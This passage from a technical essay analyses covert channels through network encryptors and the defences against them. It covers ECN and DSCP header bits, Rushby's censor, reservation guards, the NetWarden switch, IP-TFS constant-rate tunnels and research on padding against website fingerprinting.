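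He argues that if two bits are acceptable on the way out, they should be acceptable on the way in. The argument is incomplete, because the two directions carry different risks. According to Kent and Seo, the outward limits are meant to restrict covert channels, and the inward limits to stop an attacker who tampers with one stream of traffic from harming others. In practice the extra 0.6 bits probably matter little, because a malicious program waiting for instructions from outside needs very few bits, and one per packet was already enough.

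RFC 6040 also leaves the inward channel open when an administrator might think it is closed. Some older tunnel entrances can request that the exit turn ECN off. An exit that follows RFC 6040 accepts the request but still copies congestion marks to the red side. Briscoe acknowledged that an outsider could use this to send signals, but he didn't want to add a second mode for what he considered a historic concern.

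Copying the field outward can leak information even when nobody intends it to. In one of Briscoe's examples, 30 of 100 packets already have congestion marks when they reach the tunnel. An eavesdropper just outside the first encryptor would see those marks and learn that the red network was congested. RFC 3168's full option would have hidden them.

Briscoe uses the example to answer a different objection, that copying makes it hard for the tunnel exit to measure congestion inside the tunnel. The exit can still measure it because the inner headers preserve the original marks. Of the 70 packets that entered unmarked, 12 came out marked, so the marking rate inside the tunnel was 17 percent.

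### The security review

In May 2010, Stephen Hanna of Juniper Networks reviewed a draft of the new standard on behalf of the security directorate of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards. In *secdir review for draft-ietf-tsvwg-ecn-tunnel-08* (Hanna, 2010), he identified the covert channel as the main security concern. Malicious insiders could use the field to expose two bits per packet to people outside, and outsiders could use it to send information in.

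Hanna answered the concern in the same message, writing that the IPsec working group had "evidently determined" that the benefits of ECN exceeded the risk, and that the new draft only increased the benefits. He concluded that the draft was not a problem and might even improve security by preventing dropped packets, since availability is part of security. The steering group's ballot on *Tunnelling of Explicit Congestion Notification* lists only "yes" and "no objection" positions.

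The review doesn't mention that the inward channel would become wider. It also relies on the 2005 decision without reassessing it, as Briscoe does. That decision accepted a certain number of bits per packet, so the amount that can leak per second depends on the link's packet rate.

### Two bits at 10 Mb/s and at 800 Gb/s

The figures below are calculated by multiplying the packets per second on a full link by two bits, not measured or taken from the standards. The last column is the time needed to leak a one-gigabyte file.

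| Link speed | Packet size, bytes | Packets per second | Two-bit ceiling | Time for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | 1,500 | 833 | 1.7 kb/s | 56 days |
| 1 Gb/s | 1,500 | 83,333 | 167 kb/s | 13 hours |
| 100 Gb/s | 1,500 | 8.3 million | 17 Mb/s | 8 minutes |
| 800 Gb/s | 4,096 | 24.4 million | 49 Mb/s | 2 minutes 44 seconds |

At 10 megabits per second, it is reasonable to call the leak "manageable" if the secret is a large file, but not if it is an encryption key, because a 256-bit key takes about 0.15 seconds to leak even at that speed. At 800 gigabits per second, the two ECN bits alone can carry almost five times as much data as the entire 10-megabit link.

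The channel takes up a smaller share of the link's capacity in the last row than in the first, about 1/16,000 instead of 1/6,000, because the packets are larger. But the time needed to leak a file depends on the channel's absolute rate in bits per second, because the file doesn't grow when the link gets faster.

The real rate would be lower because, as Briscoe notes, genuine congestion marks interfere with the hidden message. An observer directly outside the encryptor can avoid much of this interference, since no black router has handled the packets yet and only marks from the red network are present.

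A malicious program must leak data more slowly to avoid suspicion. Suppose one packet in a hundred normally has a congestion mark and all the others have the value 10. A program that keeps to those proportions can only choose which packets to mark, which conveys at most about 0.08 bits per packet. On the 10-megabit link that is 67 bits per second, and the one-gigabyte file would take nearly four years. On the 800-gigabit link it is still about 2 megabits per second, and the file would take a little over an hour.

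RFC 4301 has no setting to close the channel. An administrator could use another red-side device to clear the ECN field before packets reach the encryptor, but this would erase any marks from red routers, and congested black routers would have to drop packets instead of marking them. The alternative is a tunnel that doesn't copy the field, such as the constant-rate tunnels later added to IPsec.

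## Filtering the bypass: censors and network guards

HAIPE and IPsec keep the bypass small by letting only a few header bits across. Some networks need whole messages to cross, such as packet headers or requests to reserve capacity, and a malicious program can hide far more data in those. Designers usually put a filter on the bypass that inspects each message and blocks or changes it if necessary.

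### Rushby's censor

Filtering the bypass is an older idea than IPsec. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, described a "secure network front end", an encryptor that sits between a site's computers and a network. A red component handles protocols and buffers messages on the computers' side, and a black component does the same on the network's side. User data passes from one to the other through a cryptographic unit. The two components also have to exchange packet headers, which travel over a separate unencrypted line, the bypass. A small program called the censor sits on that line.

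The censor is needed because the red component's software is too large and complex to verify, and a fault or hidden malicious code in it could put user data on the bypass. Rushby proposed verifying the censor instead, which is a much smaller program. If the four parts are in separate boxes, connected only as the design specifies, the censor is the only software that secrecy depends on.

Rushby wrote that the censor makes "rigid procedural checks" that the traffic looks like a legitimate protocol exchange, but he didn't list them. The obvious candidates are format, legal values and rate. Suppose the red component sends a 20-byte header for each packet in a phone call, at fifty packets per second. Without a censor, a malicious program could leak data in all 160 bits of each header, up to 8,000 bits per second.

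A format check requires every message to have the right length, the right fields in the right places, and zeros in any unused bits. A value check compares each field with the values the network uses. If there are 64 remote sites and four priorities, and the censor can predict every other field, the program can choose among only 256 headers, which limits it to eight bits per header, or 400 bits per second.

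A rate check limits the number of messages. It doesn't help much with headers, since every packet needs one, but it helps more with reservation requests, which are less frequent. If the censor lets through one request per second with eight free bits, at most 8 bits per second can leak. At that rate, a one-gigabyte file would take about 32 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 32 seconds.

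Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce the illicit bandwidth to "an acceptable level", and gave no figure. The censor can't reduce the bandwidth to zero, because the red component's choice of site 12 looks the same whether a user wanted to reach that site or 12 stands for a letter of a password.

Other leaks never reach the censor. A companion paper, *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982), lists three kinds of leak that Butler Lampson had identified. A program can leave data in shared storage, piggyback it on a legitimate message (by varying the message's length, for example), or signal by varying how fast the system runs. A malicious red component could encode data in the lengths of packets it sends through the cryptographic unit, and the censor would not see those packets.

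Timing leaks are harder to prevent when the parts share a processor, which was often cheaper than using separate boxes. Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had built a small operating-system kernel that let components share a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. Each component had its own fixed area of memory, but they took turns on the processor, and each ran until it yielded. A red program could therefore signal by varying how long it ran, if someone on the black side could detect the delay. Rushby left such channels out of his definition of security because a simple kernel can't exclude them. He noted that engineers normally responded by adding noise and slowing the channel.

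Such a censor is also useless for free text, because almost any message has a legal format. Rushby described the ACCAT Guard, which connected a highly classified system to a less classified one. It passed messages freely into the more classified system, but a human "Security Watch Officer" had to read each message going the other way and decide whether to release it. An officer can judge a paragraph of text but can't review fifty headers a second.

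### Three ways to carry a reservation request

Reservation requests have a fixed format, so they suit an automatic filter. Baker and Bose give three ways to get one across an encryptor:

- The red router writes the black network's reservation message, and the encryptor passes it through unencrypted.
- The red router tells the encryptor what to reserve, and the encryptor writes the message.
- A separate device, the network guard, carries reservation messages between the red and black routers.

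In all three, the application's own request stays encrypted, and the black network receives a combined request for all traffic of the same kind between two sites. To write the combined request, the black side needs the identity of the far encryptor, the DSCP, a virtual port number, the totals of the average rates and burst sizes, and a peak rate. It also needs a signal when a request fails or an application has finished.

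The virtual port separates reservations that have the same DSCP. Baker and Bose need it because some networks rank calls by importance, and a router that runs out of capacity takes it from the lowest rank first. An eavesdropper can also read the ranks. If each encrypted call takes 102 kilobits per second, a request for 512 kilobits per second at the top rank means five top-ranking calls, and a sudden rise in the number of those calls could be as revealing as the surge in Boak's example. Encrypting only the reservation messages wouldn't hide this, because each rank also has its own security association, with a number the eavesdropper can read.

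A malicious program can also use the requested amounts as a covert channel. If it can request any whole number of kilobits per second from 1 to 1,024, each request can carry ten bits. A filter could round every request up to a whole number of calls. With a maximum of ten calls, each request could then carry only about 3.3 bits, and the rounding would waste less than one call's worth of capacity. Baker and Bose don't propose such rounding. The Boeing scheme avoided the problem because the requested amounts never crossed in readable form.

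### The network guard, message by message

Some encryptors can't send or receive reservation messages themselves, and a site's policy may forbid its red router to know any black addresses. The guard is for these cases. It reads the table of matching red and black addresses from the encryptor, translates the addresses in each message, and increases the requested capacity to allow for the overhead of encryption. In Baker and Bose's example, host A wants to reserve capacity for traffic to host B:

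1. Host A sends a request that describes its traffic.
2. Red router A sends the request through the encrypted tunnel, so the black routers can't read it.
3. Red router B receives the decrypted request and forwards it to host B. It also returns an error message to router A through the tunnel.
4. Router A treats the error as a cue to reserve capacity on the black network. It writes a combined request and gives it to guard A.
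5. Guard A translates the request into its black-side form and passes it to black router A.
6. The request travels across the black network, where the routers can read it.
7. Black router B gives the request to guard B, which translates it back and passes it to red router B.
8. The answers follow a similar path, and the black routers reserve the capacity.

Two messages about the same traffic therefore cross the boundary at each end, one encrypted and one readable. In step 7, a message that anyone on the black network could have read, and perhaps altered, enters a red network. HAIPE lets only two bits of each packet pass from the black network to a red one in readable form.

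When a black router needs capacity for a higher-priority call, it sends a site an error message requesting a smaller reservation, and the site has to reduce the bandwidth of some of its calls or end them. A phone using 80 kilobits per second that must drop below 70 might keep its call by switching to a speech codec with a lower bit rate, but a forged request to drop to zero would end the call.

The standard's security advice is mostly about such tampering. Baker and Bose recommend integrity protection for reservation messages and suggest IPsec between neighbouring routers to keep the messages confidential. In nested networks, where traffic passes through several layers of encryptors with different levels of security, reservation messages get the lower level of protection by default. A network may therefore have to exclude weaker encryptors from reservations for its highest-ranking traffic.

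They don't discuss covert channels through the guard, and none of the guard's listed functions is a check like those of Rushby's censor. Address translation still narrows the channel, because a malicious program can't make the guard write a black address that isn't in the table. But the guard only adjusts the requested amounts for overhead, so it would also need a censor's checks if it had to stop covert channels.

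The separate guard is also expensive. Baker and Bose describe a separate guard because the people who specify some of these devices insist on one. The black network addresses reservation messages to the far encryptor, so the guard has to pick up messages that aren't addressed to it. It could share the encryptor's address, listen to everything on the line, or receive all the traffic and pass most of it on. Alternatively, the encryptor could receive everything and hand unencrypted messages to the guard. Baker and Bose prefer to put all the functions in one chassis, which they consider simplest and least risky. Rushby's kernel was an attempt to make that kind of sharing as safe as using separate boxes.

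### Bypass channels in military radios

Military software-defined radios, which do most of their signal processing in software, have a similar layout. One processor handles plaintext, another handles the encrypted signal, and a cryptographic module sits between them. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *International Tactical Radio Security Services (IRSS) API* (2011), a public presentation, describes a standard software interface for that module that includes a bypass for control traffic. Each bypass channel runs in one direction, so a radio that needs both directions opens two channels and can apply a different policy to each.

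The interface has no flow control for the bypass, so the receiving side can't ask the sender to pause. The Wireless Innovation Forum says this is because it expects little traffic there. The omission probably helps secrecy too, since "pause" and "resume" signals would run backwards along a one-way channel. The presentation covers how a program opens and uses the bypass, not which messages a radio should allow through it.

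Some radio bypasses are fast. *Method of implementing a high-speed header bypass function*, a patent application for radios in the US military's Joint Tactical Radio System, claims separation and merge logic that operates "at traffic rates". If a header crosses with every packet, the maximum bypass rate rises with the link's speed, and the filter has to keep up.

### Cleaning headers at 100 Gb/s

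A modern network switch can filter traffic as fast as it arrives, at least when filtering headers. In *NetWarden*, Xing, Kang and Chen programmed a commercial switch with 32 ports of 100 gigabits per second each to protect a rack of servers. They assume that an attacker controls a server and sends data to an accomplice by hiding it in packet headers or timing. NetWarden doesn't encrypt anything, and a tunnel encryptor would already hide most of the fields that NetWarden cleans. Its methods would still apply to any fields that a bypass leaves readable.

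Some header fields are optional or matter little to delivery, so the switch overwrites them. It clears reserved bits, replaces the packet identifier with a random number and sets the hop counter to 64. Both ends of a TCP connection count from its initial sequence number, so the switch adds the same offset to every sequence number in the connection instead of overwriting the first one. The connection still works, but the accomplice sees a different initial number from the one the server chose.

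Fields whose legitimate values vary unpredictably are harder to clean. A computer may acknowledge only part of the data it has received, and the shortfall can encode a message. The switch holds back partial acknowledgements until the full one arrives, or writes a full one itself after a timeout. The switch also clears the lowest bits of the receive window, another such field, in which a computer announces how much more data it has room for.

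| Field | Could leak without NetWarden | Could leak with NetWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Packet identifier | 16 bits per packet | 0 |
| Initial sequence number | 32 bits per connection | 0 |
| Partial acknowledgement | 11 bits per packet | 0 |
| Receive window | 16 bits per packet | 2 bits per packet |

The attacker in these tests wanted to leak a 2,048-bit encryption key. Leaking it through the receive window takes 128 packets without the filter and 1,024 with it, so the filter slows this leak but doesn't stop it.

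Messages hidden in packet timing take more work to stop. The switch measures the gaps between packets and compares them roughly with those in normal traffic. If a connection looks suspicious, software runs a more exact statistical test. If it fails, a server attached to the switch holds the connection's packets and releases them in bursts, which destroys the pattern. Without NetWarden, the accomplice decoded the message more than 80 percent of the time when the attacker varied the gaps by more than 20 microseconds, and nearly always above 400 microseconds. NetWarden cut the rate to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

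Processing the headers added only 3 to 101 nanoseconds per packet, and each port still ran at about 99.98 gigabits per second. Interfering with TCP slowed traffic more. Holding packets back made transfers take 9.8 percent longer on average and 47.7 percent longer in the worst case. Trimming the receive window made them take 28.4 percent longer on average, because it left the sender with a smaller window.

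Xing and colleagues recovered nearly all of this by misleading the sender. The switch acknowledges data before the receiver does and enlarges some of the receive windows, and the attached server keeps copies of the extra packets in case the receiver misses them. These measures cut the average slowdown to 0.06 percent for the timing defence and 0.4 percent for the receive window. They require a device that can read and write TCP headers, so with a tunnel encryptor that device would have to be on the red side.

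The attached server began losing packets above 4.5 gigabits per second. The switch's ports total 3,200 gigabits per second, so NetWarden can watch the timing of all that traffic but can alter the timing of only about 0.14 percent of it. Xing and colleagues attribute this limit to their packet-capture software and suggest a faster connection that has reached 34 gigabits per second elsewhere, which would still be only about 1 percent of the switch's capacity. An attacker could also overload the system by making many connections look suspicious. Above a set number, NetWarden shuts down any further suspicious connections, which stops the leak but may also cut off innocent users.

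### Four ways to narrow a field

These systems use or suggest four tools: allowing a field only a fixed list of values, normalising it, limiting how often it may change, and regenerating it inside the device. The table gives calculated upper bounds for each tool when applied to the DSCP on a full one-gigabit link with 1,500-byte packets.

| Treatment of the DSCP | Most it can leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
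| Copy all six bits | 500 kb/s | None |
| Allow a list of four values | 167 kb/s | Someone has to keep the list up to date |
| Normalise to one value | 0 | Routers can't tell urgent packets from others |
| Allow four values, with one change per second | 2 b/s | All packets in the same second share a priority |
| Regenerate from packet lengths and timing | Nothing that lengths and timing don't already reveal | The device may guess wrong |

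A fixed list of allowed values is the easiest filter to check, but the sender can still choose any value on it for each packet. A list also fails completely for fields whose honest values look random. Any 32-bit number is a plausible initial sequence number, so a list can't rule any out, and the filter has to change the number instead, as NetWarden does. But some random-looking values can't be changed. For example, altering the signature on a guarantee processor's report would make the signature invalid.

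Milder forms of normalising, such as rounding a reservation up to a whole number of calls or clearing the low bits of a receive window, allow a field more than one value. They keep some of the field's usefulness but still leak some information, though less than the unaltered field would.

The limit on changes gives the largest reduction short of blocking the field, but only if the device decides when a change takes effect. The figure of 2 bits per second assumes that the device reads the DSCP at a fixed moment each second and applies that value to every packet until the next reading. If the sender can choose when to make changes, as long as they are at least a second apart, the timing also carries information. A change could fall on any of about 83,000 packets each second, which raises the ceiling to about 15 bits per second. The limit suits reservations much better than the DSCP, because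 voice packets and file transfers share a busy link and need different priorities within the same second.

To regenerate a field, the device ignores the red side's value and computes its own. For example, it might detect small packets at regular intervals, classify them as a phone call and give them a high priority. A malicious program could imitate a phone call to influence the result, but an observer could see that traffic pattern anyway. Kent and Seo's encryptor already regenerates most of the outer header. When the encryptor writes a reservation message using numbers from the red router, it regenerates the format but not the amounts, so the amounts need another tool.

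A guard can combine these tools by writing each reservation request itself, sending at most one per second at a fixed moment, and accepting only 64 destinations, four priorities and ten sizes. A malicious program can then choose among 2,560 requests, so it can leak at most about 11 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key takes 23 seconds.

If the device sends its packets on its own schedule, as constant-rate tunnels do, regeneration can also remove the timing channel for all traffic at once, whereas NetWarden could only disrupt it.

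## IP-TFS: fixed-size packets at a constant rate

An encryptor that copies no header bits still reveals the size and timing of its packets. In January 2023 the IETF published a standard way to hide both, *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (RFC 9347; Hopps, 2023). It defines an IPsec tunnel that sends packets of one size at a constant rate, even when nobody is using it. This method, IP Traffic Flow Security (IP-TFS), does for packet networks roughly what the KW-26 did for teletypewriter circuits.

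### Padding packets one at a time

IPsec could already hide packet sizes and timing before IP-TFS, but inefficiently. ESP lets an encryptor add padding after the inner packet, and the receiver uses the length field in the inner header to find where the data ends. An encryptor can also send dummy packets, which the receiver recognises by the protocol number 59 inside the encrypted part.

If an encryptor padded every packet to 1,500 bytes and sent one, real or dummy, at fixed intervals, an observer would have no differences in packet size or timing to compare. But each outer packet can hold only one inner packet, so a 60-byte packet would fill only 4 percent of the outer packet. Packets this small are common because a computer downloading a file keeps sending short acknowledgements.

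Some large packets also waste bandwidth. In Hopps's calculations, encryption adds 54 bytes, so a 1,500-byte packet no longer fits in a 1,500-byte outer packet. The encryptor has to split it and pad the pieces to fill two outer packets, which doubles the bandwidth.

### Filling each packet

IP-TFS lets an outer packet hold several inner packets, or part of one:

1. The administrator chooses a bandwidth for the tunnel and a size for the outer packets. The encryptor can also find the largest size that the path accepts.
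2. The encryptor divides the bandwidth by the packet size to get the send rate.
3. Packets from the red side wait in a queue. Whenever an outer packet is due, the encryptor fills it from the queue. If an inner packet doesn't fit, the encryptor cuts it and puts the rest in the next outer packet.
4. If the queue runs out, the encryptor fills the remaining space with padding.
5. The second encryptor decrypts the outer packets, reassembles the inner ones and forwards them.

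The receiver needs little extra information to separate the inner packets, because every IP packet starts with a four-bit version number, 4 or 6, and contains its own length. A zero in place of the version number means the rest is padding. IP-TFS adds only a four-byte header to each outer packet, with an offset to the first new inner packet. The encryptor encrypts this header along with the data.

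Hopps gives an example with room for 1,400 bytes of data in each outer packet. Five inner packets are waiting, with lengths of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes. The first outer packet takes all of the first inner packet and 650 bytes of the second. The next takes the remaining 100 bytes, the two short packets and the first 1,000 bytes of the long one. The third contains only the middle of the long packet. The fourth contains the last 600 bytes of the long packet and 800 bytes of padding, so that it looks the same on the black side as the other three.

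Packing makes losses more damaging. If the network dropped the second outer packet in this example, four of the five inner packets would be incomplete. The offset in the next outer packet's header limits the damage by letting the receiver skip the broken pieces and resume at the next whole inner packet. A sender with spare bandwidth can also add padding to avoid splitting inner packets.

If the encryptor needs longer than usual to prepare the next piece of data, it can stay on time by sending a packet that contains only padding, then continue with the data afterwards, even in the middle of an inner packet. Without this option, a heavy load on the encryptor could delay outer packets, making the load visible in their timing.

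### A tunnel at one gigabit per second

With 1,500-byte outer packets, a tunnel at 1 gigabit per second sends 83,333 packets per second, or one every 12 microseconds. Encryption and the IP-TFS header take 58 bytes of each packet, which leaves 1,442 bytes for inner packets. The tunnel can therefore carry 961 megabits per second of user traffic.

In the running example, a phone call sends fifty 200-byte packets per second. The older padding method uses a whole outer packet for each voice packet, so the tunnel has room for 1,666 calls. IP-TFS packs several voice packets into each outer packet, which makes room for about 12,000 calls.

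But the tunnel sends just as much when nobody is calling. Over a day, an idle one-gigabit tunnel sends 10.8 terabytes of padding in each direction. A slower tunnel wastes less bandwidth, but large transfers take longer. The table gives calculated figures for one direction, excluding Ethernet framing.

| Tunnel bandwidth | Time between packets | Sent per idle day | Time to send a 1 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|
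| 1 Gb/s | 12 µs | 10.8 TB | 8.3 s |
| 100 Mb/s | 120 µs | 1.08 TB | 83 s |
| 10 Mb/s | 1.2 ms | 108 GB | 14 min |

The administrator has to choose the bandwidth in advance, according to how much delay users will accept at busy times. If users send more than the tunnel can carry, their packets wait in a queue on the red side, and the encryptor discards some when the queue is full, but an outside observer sees neither the delay nor the losses.

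Even with an empty queue, IP-TFS adds a small delay. At 1 gigabit per second, a packet waits up to 12 microseconds for the next outer packet to start. The second encryptor must then receive the whole outer packet before checking and decrypting it, so a short inner packet also waits for the unrelated bytes around it. Hopps calculates this wait as 1.17 microseconds for a 40-byte packet at 10 gigabits per second, so it would be 11.7 microseconds at 1 gigabit per second. The two delays total less than 24 microseconds, which doesn't matter for phones that send a packet every 20 milliseconds.

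The delay can matter on slow tunnels. A tunnel at 102 kilobits per second, the rate of the encrypted phone call, sends a 1,500-byte packet only every 117 milliseconds, which is long enough for callers to start interrupting each other. Using 576-byte packets shortens the interval to 45 milliseconds but raises the overhead from 4 to 11.2 percent of the inner traffic, because each packet carries the same 58 bytes of overhead. With 9,000-byte packets on a fast link, the overhead is 0.65 percent.

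Hopps compares the methods on a 10-gigabit Ethernet link, this time including Ethernet's framing. The table shows how much of the link's capacity inner packets can use when outer packets are 1,500 bytes long.

| Inner packet | ESP with padding | IP-TFS | ESP without padding | Ethernet without encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bytes | 2.6% | 93.8% | 35.1% | 47.6% |
| 256 bytes | 16.6% | 93.8% | 77.6% | 87.1% |
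| 576 bytes | 37.5% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 93.8% |
| 1,442 bytes | 93.8% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 1,500 bytes | 48.8% | 93.8% | 95.3% | 97.5% |

A full IP-TFS tunnel carries more small-packet traffic than unencrypted Ethernet, because Ethernet adds 38 bytes of framing overhead to each packet, while the tunnel packs many small packets into one frame. These figures apply only to a full tunnel. IP-TFS uses almost no extra bandwidth to hide the traffic pattern on a busy link, but nearly everything it sends on a quiet link is padding.

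### Header fields stay inside

RFC 4301 lets an encryptor copy up to nine bits from the inner IPv4 header to the outer one. By default, IP-TFS copies none:

- **Don't Fragment.** The encryptor never copies this flag. It cuts inner packets to fit anyway, so the flag has no bearing on the outer packet.
- **ECN.** The encryptor doesn't need to copy these bits, because the tunnel's load on the network doesn't depend on the inner traffic. Hopps recommends always writing 00 in the outer field, as in RFC 3168's limited option.
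- **DSCP.** The encryptor should not copy the priority by default, but an administrator can turn copying on or choose a fixed value.

The reasons are partly practical, since an outer packet may contain a voice packet, two acknowledgements and part of a file, all with different header values, and no single outer value would suit them all. If an administrator turns on DSCP copying, a malicious program on the red side can again leak up to 500 kilobits per second through a one-gigabit tunnel, provided it can control the inner packets that determine the outer value.

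The encryptor can still read the priority of voice packets on the red side and move them to the front of its queue. On the black side, all packets in the tunnel have the same priority. If the administrator sets it high enough for voice, file transfers and padding get that priority too, and a gigabit of padding may delay other users' traffic on the black network.

Constant-rate tunnels also close the address channel, in which a malicious program signals by choosing which of, say, 64 remote sites to contact. If the encryptor keeps a tunnel running to every site, the program's choice changes only the encrypted contents. The 64 tunnels must run permanently, so on a shared one-gigabit link each would get at most 15.6 megabits per second, even when all the traffic is for one site.

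### Constant or congestion-controlled

Hopps allows a strictly constant rate only where the user has full administrative control over every path the tunnel may take. A constant-rate tunnel doesn't slow down when routers drop packets, so on a congested public link it would take bandwidth from traffic that does, even when the tunnel is carrying only padding. The tunnel would also lose real data, because routers can't distinguish it from padding and would drop both.

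An army with its own circuits or a company that owns the cable between two buildings can meet this condition, but two offices joined across the public internet can't. Hopps also recommends a circuit breaker, which shuts the tunnel down if packet loss stays above a set level for a set time.

For networks that the user doesn't control, IP-TFS has a congestion-controlled mode. The packets keep their fixed size, but the encryptor changes the rate according to the congestion on the path. The receiver reports losses at least once per round trip, in an encrypted header that is 24 bytes long instead of four. Hopps recommends an existing formula for the rate:

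*X = 1 / (R × (√(2p/3) + 12 × √(3p/8) × p × (1 + 32p²)))*

Here X is the rate in packets per second, R is the round-trip time in seconds, and p is the loss event rate, roughly the fraction of packets lost. With a 50-millisecond round trip and one loss in 10,000 packets, the formula gives about 2,450 packets per second, or 29 megabits per second with 1,500-byte packets. One loss in 100 packets lowers the rate to 2.7 megabits per second. To reach 1 gigabit per second, the tunnel could lose only about one packet in 12 million.

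An observer can see the changing rate. According to Hopps, this is harmless as long as the inner traffic doesn't affect congestion on the outer network. It usually shouldn't, since the tunnel sends the same number of packets whether they contain data or padding.

The condition can fail if inner traffic causes other traffic outside the tunnel. Suppose staff at one office use the tunnel to start backups, and the backups travel outside it over the same crowded line. The tunnel slows down whenever a backup runs, so someone who sees only the tunnel can work out the backup schedule. A malicious program could start and stop backups to send a message. Hopps advises considering the constant-rate mode if the inner traffic affects congestion in a predictable way.

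The variable rate also lets an attacker slow the tunnel sharply by dropping one packet in a hundred, and a program on the red side could read the slowdowns as a message. If the administrator enables ECN, the attacker can do the same by marking packets, because the receiver counts each mark as a loss. Hopps advises leaving ECN off by default because its bits may form a covert channel.

*ActiveFlowMark* (2026) studied this kind of interference on Tor, a network that relays encrypted traffic through several computers to hide who is communicating with whom. The attacker limits a connection's bandwidth in a rhythmic pattern and looks for the same pattern where the traffic leaves Tor. Padding doesn't directly remove the imposed limit. The attack would reveal less about a tunnel between two fixed offices, because the tunnel's outer addresses already identify both ends. But if some of the decrypted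 traffic continues across another network, an attacker might recognise the pattern there and link that traffic to the tunnel.

### Padding against website identification

IP-TFS uses a lot of bandwidth for padding on a quiet link, which raises the question of whether a lighter padding scheme would be enough. In the best-known test, *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*, Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) tried to identify which web page someone was loading through an encrypted tunnel, using only packet lengths, directions and times.

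Dyer and colleagues used two existing collections of recorded page loads, one with 2,000 pages and one with 775. In each trial, they picked a set of pages at random and used 20 recordings of each. A classifier learned from 16 of the recordings and tried to identify the page in the other four. They simulated nine defences, applying each to both the training and the test recordings, so the attacker had learned what defended traffic looked like.

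The results below are for a classifier by Panchenko and colleagues, the strongest of the three published attacks tested, on sets of 128 pages from the smaller collection. Random guessing would be right less than 1 percent of the time. The last two rows are for BuFLO, a constant-rate defence that Dyer and colleagues added as a deliberately inefficient comparison.

| Defence | Extra bandwidth | Pages identified |
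|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.2% |
| Same random padding on every packet in a session, up to 248 bytes | 7.1% | 90.6% |
| Pad every packet to the maximum size | 58.1% | 89.8% |
| Traffic morphing (imitate another page's packet lengths) | 49.8% | 88.7% |
| Direct target sampling (a simpler kind of imitation) | 66.5% | 81.8% |
| BuFLO, cheapest setting | 93.5% | 27.3% |
| BuFLO, most expensive setting | 418.8% | 5.1% |

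Padding every packet to the maximum size hides individual lengths, but it barely helped because the attacker could still count packets, and a large page needs more of them than a small one. Dyer and colleagues built a classifier that used only the total bytes in each direction. Against the most effective defence they tested it on, it still identified the correct page 41 percent of the time from 128 candidates, and more than 98 percent of the time from two.

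The padding worked much better against weaker attacks. It cut the accuracy of another published classifier, which relied on the relative frequency of packet lengths, from 98.9 to 4.7 percent. Testing it only against that classifier would have made it look nearly perfect.

BuFLO sends fixed-size packets at fixed intervals, like IP-TFS, but stops some time after the page has loaded. Its lowest-overhead setting sends 1,000 bytes every 40 milliseconds and stops as soon as the data runs out, so the duration reveals the size of the page. This setting raised the accuracy of a classifier that used only loading time, from 9.9 to 27.3 percent, because the slow tunnel exaggerated the differences between pages. The highest-overhead setting sends 1,500 bytes every 20 milliseconds for at least ten seconds, so most pages finish within the same period.

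A constant-rate IP-TFS tunnel avoids this leak only if it stays up continuously. If an administrator starts the tunnel when somebody begins browsing and closes it afterwards, the duration leaks again.

An always-on tunnel used by one person wastes most of its bandwidth. The BuFLO setting with the highest overhead, left running all day, sends about 13 gigabytes in both directions combined. The median page load in the smaller collection was about 236 kilobytes, so a person who loads a hundred pages a day needs about 24 megabytes. The tunnel would send about 550 times that much. A tunnel shared by a busy office wastes a much smaller proportion.

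The attacker also had several advantages in the experiment. The attacker knew the possible pages in advance, browsers held no saved copies of earlier pages, and only one page loaded at a time. In a tunnel between two offices, hundreds of people's traffic would overlap, which should make the attack harder. Dyer and colleagues suggest that some defences may work very well for phone calls.

### Newer defences

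Later research mostly supports the conclusion that light padding isn't enough. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) reports that deep-learning attacks can still find identifying features in traffic protected by adaptive padding, which inserts dummy packets to disrupt the pattern. Tor already gives packets a fixed size, so these attacks use timing and direction.

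*WiFinger* (2025) seems to find the opposite. Its attack recognises events in smart-home traffic from sequences of packets. Padding the packets was the most effective defence, while changing the traffic's shape had very little effect. But the paper limits this result to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the padding. Dyer and colleagues let their attacker train on padded traffic, which is the safer assumption when choosing a defence.

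Some researchers have tried to calculate the best possible attack instead of testing attacks one by one. *Lightening the Load* (2025) considers all the pages that could have produced the same observed traffic. The attacker's best strategy is to guess the most likely one. If five pages look identical and are equally popular, that guess is right 20 percent of the time, but if one of them accounts for 80 percent of the visits, it is right 80 percent of the time. Even a perfect constant-rate tunnel, which gives an observer no new information, can't prevent the observer from guessing the most popular page and being right as often as people visit it.

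Other designs try to send fewer dummy packets by letting the traffic pattern vary. *An Efficient Web Traffic Defence Against Timing-Analysis Attacks* (2016) shapes traffic to follow recorded patterns, and its dummy packets typically add less than 20 percent to the traffic on lightly loaded links. A constant-rate tunnel on such a link would send mostly dummy packets.

*Classification of Encrypted IoT Traffic Despite Padding and Shaping* (2021) describes a scheme that sends packets at a constant rate during periods of fixed length. Some periods contain real traffic, and others, added at random, contain only dummy packets. The line can be silent between periods, so the scheme sends less data than an always-on tunnel, but an observer can count the active periods.

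*NetShaper* (2023) adapts the traffic to the current load and uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn from the output. Like IP-TFS, it can run in a VPN gateway, and it sends many users' traffic through one tunnel so that they share the overhead.

IP-TFS can also vary its rate, because the receiving encryptor must accept changes in packet size and rate. The standard gives no guarantee about what a varying rate reveals, but the leak from a simple schedule is easy to bound. Suppose the encryptor chooses one of four rates at the start of each hour, according to recent demand. A malicious program that controls the demand can leak at most two bits per hour, so leaking a 256-bit key would take more than five days. If the tunnel runs at 1 gigabit per second for eight hours a day and at 10 megabits per second for the rest, it sends 3.7 terabytes a day in each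 direction, compared with 10.8 at a constant 1 gigabit per second. However, any observer can see which hours are busy.

### Keeping to the schedule

These calculations all assume that packets leave exactly on time. Dyer and colleagues simulated perfect intervals and acknowledged that real systems would have difficulty producing them. If an encryptor sends packets a few microseconds late when it has real data to process, an observer with a precise clock may be able to tell data from padding.

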